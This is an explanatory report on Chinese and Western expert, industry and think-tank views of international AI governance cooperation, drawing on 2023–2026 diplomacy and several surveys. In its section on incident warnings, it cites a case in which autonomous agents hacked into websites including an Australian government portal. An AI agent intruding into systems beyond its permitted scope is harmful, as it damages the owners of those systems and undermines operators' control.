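# Do Experts, Companies and Think Tanks in China and the West Want International Cooperation on AI Governance?

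## What cooperation on AI governance means and who is being asked

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. A country can handle some of it alone, such as rules on labelling AI-made video. Other parts deal with dangers that cross borders, such as cyberattacks, AI-assisted bioweapons or software agents that act outside their operators' control. Governments, scientists and companies have argued, especially since 2023, over how much of this work countries should do together. Most of the argument concerns China and the United States, because their companies build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

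People disagree about which side is unwilling to cooperate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US company Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, he argues, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. This assumes that Chinese projects would not slow down too. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the British research organisation GovAI, objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody can say how large the lead would have to be. Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, Americans can keep citing China as the obstacle without finding out what China would agree to.

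Others say the reluctance comes from Washington. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, endorsed dialogue with China in September 2026 but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

Both accusations are claims about what people want. A researcher can partly check them by asking those people and by examining what they have published, signed and funded.

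### From talks to treaties

International cooperation covers anything that governments, experts or companies of different countries do together on AI governance. Its forms differ greatly in what they require of participants, and recent dealings between the US and China include examples of most of them.

Talks are the least demanding form of cooperation, because a government can attend every session without changing anything at home. In September 2026, for example, the two governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI.

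Shared terms and tests come next, and even terms can be hard to agree on. The White House announced that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI. The US administration now officially uses the phrase for all AI, though elsewhere it means AI far more capable than people. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", which does not commit China to using it. Two months later, the state news agency Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

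With shared tests, laboratories in two countries would measure a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a bioweapon, in the same way and compare results. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed something milder in November, when he said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

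Incident warnings require a government to tell a rival about a failure while it is still happening. The September agreement included a channel for such warnings, but Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, fund manager Stephen Wu asked whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The same article cites researcher Christopher LaRoche on a recent case in which autonomous agents run by the US company OpenAI hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. If the agents had entered Chinese infrastructure instead, LaRoche argued, it is unclear how Washington would have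 assured Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way.

Common standards would hold developers in both countries to the same requirements. Under these and the forms of cooperation that follow, companies might have to delay or redesign a product. An international body would add staff, a budget and perhaps powers of inspection, as the International Atomic Energy Agency has for civilian nuclear programmes. A binding treaty is the most demanding form, because governments give up some legal freedom and will usually want proof that the others are complying. One treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which the US, the UK and the European Union signed in September 2024 but China did not. On a treaty between the US and China, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the same newspaper that an arms control agreement for AI was "very, very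 unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Somebody who favours "cooperation" could have any of these forms in mind. When a survey or statement doesn't specify the form, it is safest to interpret agreement as support for the least demanding forms.

### Support, priority and expectation

A second ambiguity is what it means to want cooperation. People can support an agreement without being willing to fall behind competitors for it or expecting it to happen. For example, an engineer at an AI company in Shanghai or San Francisco might tell a pollster that the US and China should agree on tests for dangerous models. She might still object if her manager suggested delaying a release for three months until such tests exist, because a competitor would release first. She might also put the odds of an agreement within five years at one in ten.

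Her first answer expresses support, meaning she thinks cooperation would be good or is needed. The second shows that cooperation is not a priority for her, since she will not give up time or a lead over rivals for it. The third is an expectation, a prediction of what will happen whether or not she wants it. The three answers are compatible, and a newspaper could quote any one of them as "what industry thinks".

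Chan's remark about arms control is an expectation, so it doesn't show whether Chan would welcome a treaty. Expectations can also affect priorities, because people seldom make sacrifices for something they believe will not happen. A low ranking for cooperation may therefore reflect pessimism about the other side more than indifference to the goal. Surveys that collect only rankings cannot distinguish pessimism from indifference.

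### Academics, companies and think tanks

The evidence concerns academics, companies and think tanks. Academics include the scientists who build AI systems as well as scholars of law, politics and international relations. The companies that matter most are the developers of frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the US and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent in China. Think tanks study policy and advise on it. "The West" includes the US, Canada, the UK and the rest of Europe. Many of the surveys and most of the headlines are American, and the views of US security specialists are a poor guide to those of, for example, Canadian computer scientists.

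The groups in China do not correspond exactly to those in the West. Many Chinese think tanks and laboratories belong to a university, a ministry or some other part of the state. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), among the best known abroad, is part of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Public universities have Communist Party committees in their leadership. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is under the industry ministry, and the city government backs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does technical research. Several such institutions now form the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that represents China abroad on AI safety. Not all Chinese organizations in the field are part of the state. Concordia AI, for example, is a social enterprise in Beijing.

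Western think tanks also depend on outside funding, though from more varied sources. Brookings gets money from foundations, companies, individuals and some governments. RAND, an American research organisation, earns much of its income from US government contracts. GovAI relies mainly on philanthropy, including from donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Some groups are based at universities, such as DigiChina, a Stanford project that follows Chinese technology policy.

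Experts' publications reflect these ties. After the presidents of the two countries met in Beijing in May 2026, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the meeting with a new vision of "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". According to Xinhua, Xi Jinping used the same phrase in talks with Donald Trump in November. The Tsinghua CISS report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* opens with the leaders' agreement to start an AI dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* analysed the "uncertain promise" of the same new channels.

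Three publications prove little, and a Chinese scholar who repeats an official phrase may also believe it. But Beijing publicly favours international cooperation on AI, so a Chinese expert who does the same runs no risk, and the statement is weak evidence of what the expert privately believes. An American who calls for a global AI body contradicts the current administration, though perhaps not the foundation that pays their salary. Survey researchers call the general problem social desirability bias, because people tend to give the answer they think others approve of. It probably inflates stated support for cooperation in China. In the West, it could raise or lower stated support, depending on the audience.

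### Official and unofficial dialogue

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. In Track 1 dialogue, officials speak for their governments. Track 2 dialogue involves only private experts, who can propose ideas freely because they cannot commit their governments to anything. Track 1.5 dialogue includes both groups, and the officials often attend in a personal capacity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements since 2023, are closest to Track 2.

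In China, the distinction between official and unofficial dialogue is less clear. A researcher at a ministry's institute formally counts as a private expert, but Western participants often assume, sometimes with satisfaction, that the conversation will reach officials. Experts outside government also work on the official talks. In October 2026, a panel at Brookings discussed how the two governments might run their new AI dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

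Track 1 agreements are evidence about what governments want. They are indirectly relevant to experts, companies and think tanks because they affect what an expert or a company can comfortably say and which proposals look realistic.

### What governments have said and agreed since 2023

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short set of nonbinding principles that asserts every country's equal right to develop AI and supports a role for the United Nations. Two weeks later, at Bletchley Park in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the US, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which is also nonbinding. It warned of possibly catastrophic harm from frontier AI and called for joint work to understand the risks.

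Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until 2026, according to *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* in The Straits Times. China meanwhile looked for other partners. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

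The two governments returned to the subject when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and their leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry described a broader aim of AI serving "the progress of human civilisation".

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, held consultations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to China's commerce ministry, they established the AI dialogue and held its first session during these consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. After Xi's state visit to Washington, which followed, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. Some accounts give a later start. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway'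 for global governance* reports that the US administration planned "inaugural" talks for November. The commerce ministry's version is more likely, because the White House itself announced a "next" exchange by November.

The two governments appear to want different things from the arrangement. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same. At the White House, Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, with the United Nations in a central role. Kratsios had ruled out something close to this.

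Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. Xinhua reported that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for human control of the technology, but its account doesn't mention military use. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it.

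The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way") that both sides had confirmed the dialogue's next session for 27 November. No public account of that session seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

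## Surveys of AI researchers and students

Pollsters have seldom asked AI researchers whether they want countries to cooperate. Most surveys cover forecasts, such as when machines will outperform people, or concerns about AI. The few questions about international bodies, treaties or relations between the US and China date mainly from 2019 to 2024, and AI has changed so much since then that the answers are best treated as a record of what researchers thought at the time.

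### Whom machine-learning researchers trust

The fullest evidence on international institutions comes from Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues' *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In September and October 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. The paper compares these researchers' answers with those of 2,000 American adults surveyed by the polling firm YouGov in 2018.

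Respondents rated how much they would trust organisations to act in the public's interest if those organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust). Each person rated five organisations drawn at random from a longer list, so most of the averages are based on 100 to 130 answers.

Researchers gave the United Nations an average trust score of 1.74, a little below "a fair amount of trust". The American public gave it 1.06, or roughly "not too much". Researchers gave the European Union 1.98 and a hypothetical intergovernmental AI laboratory, similar to the physics centre CERN, 2.08. They trusted national institutions much less, and they disagreed with the public most about the armed forces. Respondents working in the US gave the US military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56, one of the public's highest scores for any institution.

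A researcher might trust the UN's motives but not support a treaty, because they think the UN is too slow to regulate anything. But distrust of the UN would be a reason to oppose an international AI body, and in 2019 researchers distrusted the UN less than Americans in general did.

Zhang and colleagues also looked up where respondents took their first degrees, which allows a rough comparison between people educated in China and in the US. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 3, with the number of answers in brackets.

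| | All researchers | First degree in US | First degree in China | US public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the UN | 1.74 (122) | 1.73 (22) | 1.85 (19) | 1.06 (802) |
| Trust in an intergovernmental AI laboratory | 2.08 (114) | 2.13 (25) | 2.09 (12) | 1.30 (1,392) |
| Trust in the US government | 0.94 (113) | 1.08 (23) | 1.00 (19) | 1.05 (743) |
| Trust in the Chinese government | 0.38 (115) | 0.14 (27) | 1.30 (14) | no figure |
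| Importance of treaties on autonomous weapons | 2.47 (157) | 2.41 (38) | 2.57 (25) | 2.58 (757) |
| Importance of reducing risks from US–China competition | 1.77 (159) | 1.90 (39) | 2.26 (17) | 2.52 (766) |

People educated in the two countries differed sharply over the Chinese government but rated the UN and the imagined laboratory about the same. If larger samples gave the same result, that would support working through neutral bodies. However, the groups were too small for the smaller differences to be meaningful.

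The Chinese graduates also don't represent researchers in China well, because most of them had probably gone abroad. Only respondents working in the US or China rated the two countries' militaries, and just ten of those 126 answers came from people in China.

### How researchers ranked relations with China

The last two rows of the table come from a separate question, in which Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for tech companies and governments to "carefully manage" each of 13 issues over the next ten years. Researchers rated "Reducing risks from US-China competition over AI" lowest, well below the next-lowest issue, bias in hiring, which scored 2.18. The American public rated US-China competition far higher than researchers did.

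The result suggests that researchers gave relations between the two countries a low priority, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that their wording affected it. Researchers may have thought the risks were real but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would reduce them, in which case the low score would partly reflect pessimism.

The same list gives some support to this reading. One of its 13 issues was developing treaties against the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose a target and fire without further human input. Researchers rated it 2.47, joint sixth. Such a treaty would achieve little without the US and China, so researchers evidently did not object to binding deals between rivals as such.

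Neither score shows what trade-offs respondents would make, because they rated each issue separately and could call all of them important. Around 2023, the news outlet Axios, the polling firm Generation Lab and Syracuse University came closer to forcing a choice when they asked more than 200 American computer science professors who should regulate AI. According to CoinGeek's *AI regulation insights expert survey reveals key findings*, 22% chose a global organisation or treaty. More chose a new AI agency, and 16% chose Congress. Some of the professors who gave other answers may still have wanted an international arrangement in addition to a national regulator.

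Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that 68% of researchers wanted AI safety research to get more priority than it had. The share was 47% in a similar 2016 survey, but that survey defined safety research differently, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The 2019 definition covered work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The 68% figure is not evidence of support for international cooperation, because a country can fund all of that work alone and a researcher can want it without caring about diplomacy.

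Zhang and colleagues asked respondents what they would do if their own organisation decided to develop lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Saying so in a questionnaire is easier than doing it, but more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against a Pentagon AI project the year before, and Google did not renew the contract. The survey had no comparable question about what respondents would personally give up for cooperation.

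### What 60.7% of Chinese students meant

The best-known figure from inside China comes from an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious in the country, with about half from each (Corvino and Li 2024, *Survey*). Corvino and Li recruited the students through "Treehole" platforms, online forums open only to a university's current students, and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80).

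Students had to say how far they agreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". The result was that 60.7% disagreed, 25.68% agreed and 13.62% were neutral or unsure. (The article's online summary has lost some digits and gives the first figure as 7%.)

Corvino and Li did not have a random sample, because students saw a notice and decided whether to take part. The error in the 60.7% figure could therefore be larger than the margin of about three percentage points either way that a random sample of 1,028 would have. Suppose that half of all students at the two universities follow AI closely, and that 70% of them would disagree with the statement, compared with 42% of the rest. The true share who disagree would then be 56%, but if the students who follow AI were twice as likely to fill in the questionnaire, the survey would produce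 60.7%. Nobody knows whether the real bias was larger, smaller or in the other direction, and a bigger sample recruited in the same way would not remove it.

Students said whether they thought cooperation was necessary for safety, which is different from saying whether they support it. Most who think it necessary presumably also support it, but some may have disagreed with the statement because they expect AI to be unsafe whatever the two countries do. Others may expect AI to be safe without cooperation and still welcome it for other reasons. The question also leaves open what "cooperation" would involve, whether students expected it to happen and what they would want China to give up for it.

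Survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they read. Agreeing here meant calling cooperation unnecessary, so this tendency would have lowered the 60.7% figure, which strengthens the result.

Another question in the survey did involve a trade-off. When asked about a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, 35.16% of the students were in favour and 43.29% were against. Some of the students who called cooperation necessary were therefore unwilling to back a measure that would require a great deal of it.

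They may have seen no reason to stop. Eighty per cent thought AI would do more good than harm, and only 17.32% agreed that it could become a threat to the human race. More students ranked surveillance or loss of privacy as the top risk of AI than any other. The many who thought safety would require American help probably had everyday harms in mind more than catastrophe.

### Would students have said otherwise?

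Social desirability bias, the tendency to give approved answers, could have inflated the 60.7%. Even in anonymous surveys, people overstate how often they vote and understate how much they drink. Chinese students may also have been reluctant to say that China can manage without the US, because that contradicts the official line.

Corvino and Li acknowledge that political pressure may have affected some answers. They considered most of their questions apolitical, except those on cooperation and on regulation by the Chinese government, which 85.3% of students supported. On both topics, the popular answer matches government policy. Participants gave no names, but they submitted their WeChat IDs to be paid. WeChat is China's main messaging and payment app, and most accounts are tied to a phone number registered under a real name.

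Corvino and Li mainly reply by comparing the results with those in the US, where respondents face no pressure to please Beijing. Large majorities of Americans also want their government to regulate AI, including 82% in one poll. This is a reasonable defence of the result on regulation, but it works less well for cooperation, because they had no American poll with the same question. In the nearest one, 59% of voters supported a US–China agreement to ban AI in drone warfare. In another, 71% disapproved of the chip company Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. Corvino and Li themselves call American views on cooperation "at least mixed".

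In a LessWrong discussion of *Survey*, one of the researchers behind it wrote that the students they met had not seemed worried about filling it in and were mostly amused, but added "that's just vibes". This is some evidence that the students weren't answering out of fear. It is weaker evidence that they weren't answering out of habit, since a relaxed student can still repeat an opinion often heard in official speeches on the subject.

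On other questions, though, at least some participants felt free to give answers that officials might not like. Surveillance is a delicate subject in China, yet 26.64% of the students named surveillance or loss of privacy as the risk that concerned them most. A quarter also gave the answer on cooperation that officials would favor less.

If more than one in six of the students who disagreed were hiding another view, the true share who disagree would be below half. The two sides would be level if about three in ten of them privately believed that AI will be safe without cooperation. Both are possible, but most of the students who took part probably thought cooperation necessary, though the size of that majority is uncertain.

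Researchers can measure this kind of concealment with a list experiment. They give half the participants three harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same three statements plus the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, and participants never have to say which statements they agree with. Corvino and Li asked their question directly, so their data cannot provide this estimate.

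### Zeng Yi's surveys

Two earlier Chinese surveys come from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing. Its founder, Zeng Yi, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who often speaks abroad about AI risk. Both surveys included people working in AI as well as the wider public. Neither report includes a result on international cooperation, but they help explain the students' answers.

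The older survey, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021. Zeng and Sun posted the questionnaire online and spread it partly through WeChat contacts. About 29% of participants were AI scholars or worked in AI research and development. The survey defined "strong AI" as systems that match or surpass people at everything. Of all participants, 77.13% said that it should be developed and 68.41% said that it would pose a risk to human existence, which means that many must have held both opinions.

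Among Corvino and Li's students, 17.32% saw AI as a threat to the human race, 51 points lower than the share in Zeng and Sun's survey. The different samples and dates may explain part of the gap, but the wording probably matters more. Zeng and Sun asked about a hypothetical machine that equals or surpasses humans in every respect, while Corvino and Li asked how worried students were that "machines with AI" could eventually become a threat. Such a large gap between two surveys in one country suggests that the answers to any single question, including the one about cooperation, are weak evidence on their own.

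*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority". A year earlier, 70% of 1,001 American voters had agreed with the same sentence. Elite students in China are therefore not alone in worrying less than the public. The Harvard students gave up nothing by agreeing, so their answers measure support for reducing the risk, not how much priority they would give it.

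Zeng's second survey followed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Zeng had signed a call for such a pause, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a report by MIRI, an American institute that warns of extinction from AI. By 4 April, 566 people from most parts of China had answered an online questionnaire. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng also directs, published the results in *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023).

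Of the respondents, 27.39% supported the pause proposed in the letter and another 5.65% wanted to pause all research on large models, while 30.57% were opposed and 29.51% did not believe a pause would be effective. The last answer is about whether a pause would work, so it doesn't show whether respondents wanted one. Some who gave it wrote that a real stop was impossible or that the call was just for show. A few of them might have supported a pause if other countries' compliance could be verified, but they can't be identified from the questionnaire.

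By contrast, 90.81% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services. Among people who worked on large models, 45.71% opposed the pause and 81.43% supported the framework. Chinese AI developers in 2023 were thus much more willing to accept rules than a pause, at least when surveyed by an institute known for its interest in AI ethics. Their own government would set such rules, so the 90.81% does not measure support for international ones.

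Translation adds another difficulty. Corvino and Li modelled their questions largely on American polls, and had to replace "transformative AI" with the Chinese term for "frontier AI" because the phrase has no natural Chinese equivalent. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a review of public surveys on AI, found that they often contain Western assumptions about ethics and social values. For instance, an American asked about state regulation may think of a restraint on government power, while a student in Beijing may think of ordinary administration.

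### Surveys published since 2025

Newer surveys of AI researchers are larger, but their published results include little about relations between countries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to the largest of these surveys, from University College London (UCL). The team invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and 7.6% took part between 20 June and 22 July 2024.

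About 8% of the respondents who named a country, roughly 300 people, worked in China. That is many more than in Zhang and colleagues' survey. However, they had published in English and answered in English, and O'Donovan and colleagues do not report their results separately.

The paper contains no question on treaties, international bodies or US–China cooperation, but 3,718 people answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers. Geopolitics, meaning conflict or competition between countries, accounted for 0.2%, or about seven people.

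This suggests that few researchers in 2024 were thinking mainly about rivalry between states. It does not mean that they opposed cooperation, since each was asked for a single worry. Someone who most feared AI-assisted crime might have welcomed police forces and laboratories working together across borders. Zeng's survey on the pause had a similar result. According to its report, 0.15% of participants commented on the danger of large models as a tool of competition between nations, which would be one person at most.

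Some researchers may also worry little about catastrophe because they know little about AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophic risk. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger implausible have little reason to study it. If familiarity does raise concern, support for cooperation against such risks could grow as more researchers learn about AI safety.

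A 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, has a chapter on geopolitics. The report drew on a panel of 24 experienced researchers and a survey of 475 others, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues cite its finding that 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing human-level AI. These respondents favoured caution over speed in designing AI systems, but a researcher could hold that view without wanting any agreement with another country.

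Surveys of specialists in AI risk have trouble reaching experts in China. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's results. Of its 272 participants, 17 gave their region as Asia, compared with 91 from North America and 76 from Europe. Nine worked at frontier AI companies. Such a panel can hardly represent Chinese experts or frontier AI companies.

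In July 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommended surveying AI experts in the US and China on what the risks are and which remedies are most promising. It predicted contradictory answers and no clear majority, but suggested that some unexpected agreement might emerge within and across the two countries. To learn how highly experts prioritize a remedy, as well as whether they support it, the pollsters would have to add a question about what each expert would give up for it, such as how long a delay they would accept for a shared safety test, and word it equivalently in both languages.

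## Surveys of foreign-policy and security specialists

Diplomats, defence officials and think-tank researchers advise governments on AI agreements and would help to negotiate them. Three American think tanks surveyed such specialists between November 2025 and July 2026. They asked about treaties and arms control in more detail than surveys of AI researchers have, but most respondents were American and hardly any were Chinese.

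### Forecasts for 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank and membership organisation, ran its survey from 30 April to 16 June 2026 with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US philanthropy. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses. Of these, 237 covered the whole questionnaire and 119 covered only the first two sections. The questions about treaties and who might bring them about were in the third section, so at most 243 people answered them.

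Respondents predicted how coherent international AI governance would be by 2035. The scale ran from a separate, competing framework in each major country up to common, enforced rules that all major countries follow, which scored 100. More than 80% chose the more fragmented half of the scale, and the median answer was 29.

The slider covered only common rules and enforcement, so a respondent could choose 29 and still expect regular talks, incident warnings and shared tests.

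CFR also asked how seven possible events would change the forecast if they happened within three years. More than 70% of respondents thought a binding treaty or framework would make governance more coherent. This is nearly true by definition, because the coherent end of the slider is mostly defined by binding common rules, so one might have expected a higher figure. Some of the other respondents may think countries could adopt a treaty and carry on much as before.

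More than 70% also expected greater coherence after a serious AI accident, and only 9% thought an accident would make little difference. Brandt and Segal write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that these respondents consider an accident "the most likely trigger for change". But the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked what effect each event would have if it happened, not which event was most likely to happen. In contrast, 53% thought that a conflict between the US and China would fragment governance further.

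CFR also asked what would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework, if one emerged by 2035. The largest group chose a bilateral agreement between the US and China. The alternatives included the European Union, a process led by the United Nations, and the US with its close partners. Because the question assumed that a framework had emerged, the result doesn't show that respondents expect a US–China agreement. Brandt and Segal call one "a dim prospect". CFR separately asked how likely a binding treaty with verification was, but Brandt and Segal don't discuss the answers.

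Forty-three percent of respondents said a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents were thinking of Cold War arms control, which limited how many countries had the weapons. China's government, by contrast, says it wants a central role for the UN and an equal right for every country to develop AI. An American expert and a Chinese official could therefore both favour a treaty but want very different terms.

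CFR did not ask respondents whether they wanted a treaty. Its closest question was which of four futures would be most stabilising, two with coherent governance and two without. The survey is therefore evidence of what respondents expected, but gives almost no evidence of whether they supported a treaty or how highly they prioritised one.

The sample is also largely North American. CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and those of the Council of Councils, its global network of foreign-policy institutes. Of the about 232 respondents who gave details of themselves, 84% said they were based in North America, 5% (about 12 people) in Europe, and 3% (about seven) in East Asia and the Pacific. That region includes Japan, South Korea and Australia, so none of the seven may have been from China.

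Respondents' sectors were more mixed. A third worked in private companies outside AI, 22% in academic or research institutions, 12% in national governments, 11% in think tanks and 10% in AI laboratories or infrastructure firms. Academics, think tanks and the AI industry together made up less than half of the sample. Only about 23 respondents came from the AI industry, too few to establish what AI companies expect.

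The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked a different question and got a more hopeful-sounding answer. In November and December 2025, it asked 447 strategists and forecasters which field would see the greatest increase in international cooperation over the next ten years (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues 2026, *Welcome to 2036*). Twenty percent chose technology governance and 4% chose nuclear nonproliferation. Climate change got 19%, down from 49% two years earlier.

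Technology governance covers more than AI, and even the fastest-growing field of cooperation may not grow much. The same respondents were pessimistic about existing institutions; 71% expected the UN to lose influence and 6% expected it to gain influence. This pessimism may help explain why CFR's respondents looked to Washington and Beijing for a binding agreement. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) surveyed citizens of 72 countries, but 231 of the respondents were American and one was Chinese.

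### What American security specialists want

The Institute for Security and Technology, another American think tank, asked respondents more about what the US should do. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations through professional networks and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior diplomats.

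The table gives the answers most directly related to cooperation. The question about nuclear systems went only to people with relevant expertise, and 42 took that part of the survey.

| Question | Answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons? | 61% yes, 10% no, 17% uncertain, the rest "other" | Support |
| How concerning is the lack of international norms for military AI? | 66% concerned | Support, indirectly |
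| How should arms control deal with AI in nuclear systems? | 72% confidence-building measures, 62% bans on particular uses, 26% informal norms alone | Support for particular forms |
| How effective is international coordination against catastrophic AI risk? | 44% effective, the lowest of the approaches listed | Belief that it works |
| Should AI development favour speed or safety? | 29% speed, 32% safety, 38% balanced | Priority of safety over speed |
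| How will AI affect the risk of escalation between the US and China? | 54% increase it, 7% reduce it | Expectation |

Support for arms control was probably a little higher than 61%, because most of the 14 people who chose "other" gave qualified support in their comments. Confidence-building measures, the most popular option for nuclear systems, are steps such as telling a rival how one's forces use AI, so that neither side misreads the other in a crisis.

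Respondents rated several diplomatic risks from one to five, and more than a third gave the lack of military norms a five. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, no other risk received a single five. About a hundred people rated each item, so this strange result suggests that the survey displayed or recorded the other items differently. If it did, the lack of norms may not have been the top diplomatic concern, though two-thirds of respondents would still have been worried about it.

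Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also give two sets of figures for how effective respondents considered the main safeguards against catastrophe, and international coordination comes last in both. In the summary of their policy chapter, 79% have confidence in testing and evaluation and 74% in technical safeguards. In the detailed findings, 74% and 69% rate them four or five out of five. The summary may have left out people who answered "unsure". If 6% or 7% gave that answer for each safeguard, both pairs of figures would be right, and the 44% for international coordination would be somewhat lower as a share of everyone asked.

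Coordination came last, but respondents disagreed about it more than about any other approach. Sizeable groups gave it each rating from one to five.

The survey was funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI and published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that at the launch event the institute's national security lead, Hamza Chaudhry, wanted official talks covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and nuclear systems, and said "it's very important that we start talking to the Chinese in detail". The funder's campaigning is a reason for caution about the 61%. But the funder is unlikely to have wanted a low score for international coordination, which is some reassurance that its views didn't determine the findings.

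Recruitment is a bigger worry. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who see AI as an important policy issue were probably more likely to take part, and such people may also be more in favour of AI agreements. Sixteen respondents answered in an interview, which may have added some social desirability bias.

### Wanting agreements without expecting much from them

Of the 111 specialists surveyed, 61% want the US to pursue arms control, but only 44% think international coordination works well against catastrophe. If everyone answered both questions, at least 17% of them, or about 19 people, want arms control without rating coordination as effective. The number could be as high as 62, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published only totals, which do not narrow the range.

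The wording of the questions explains much of this. One question was about weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets. The other was about catastrophic risk from AI, which also includes terrorists using a model to design a pathogen and systems escaping their developers' control. A treaty on military drones would do little to prevent either, so a person can consistently want the treaty and doubt that coordination will prevent a catastrophe.

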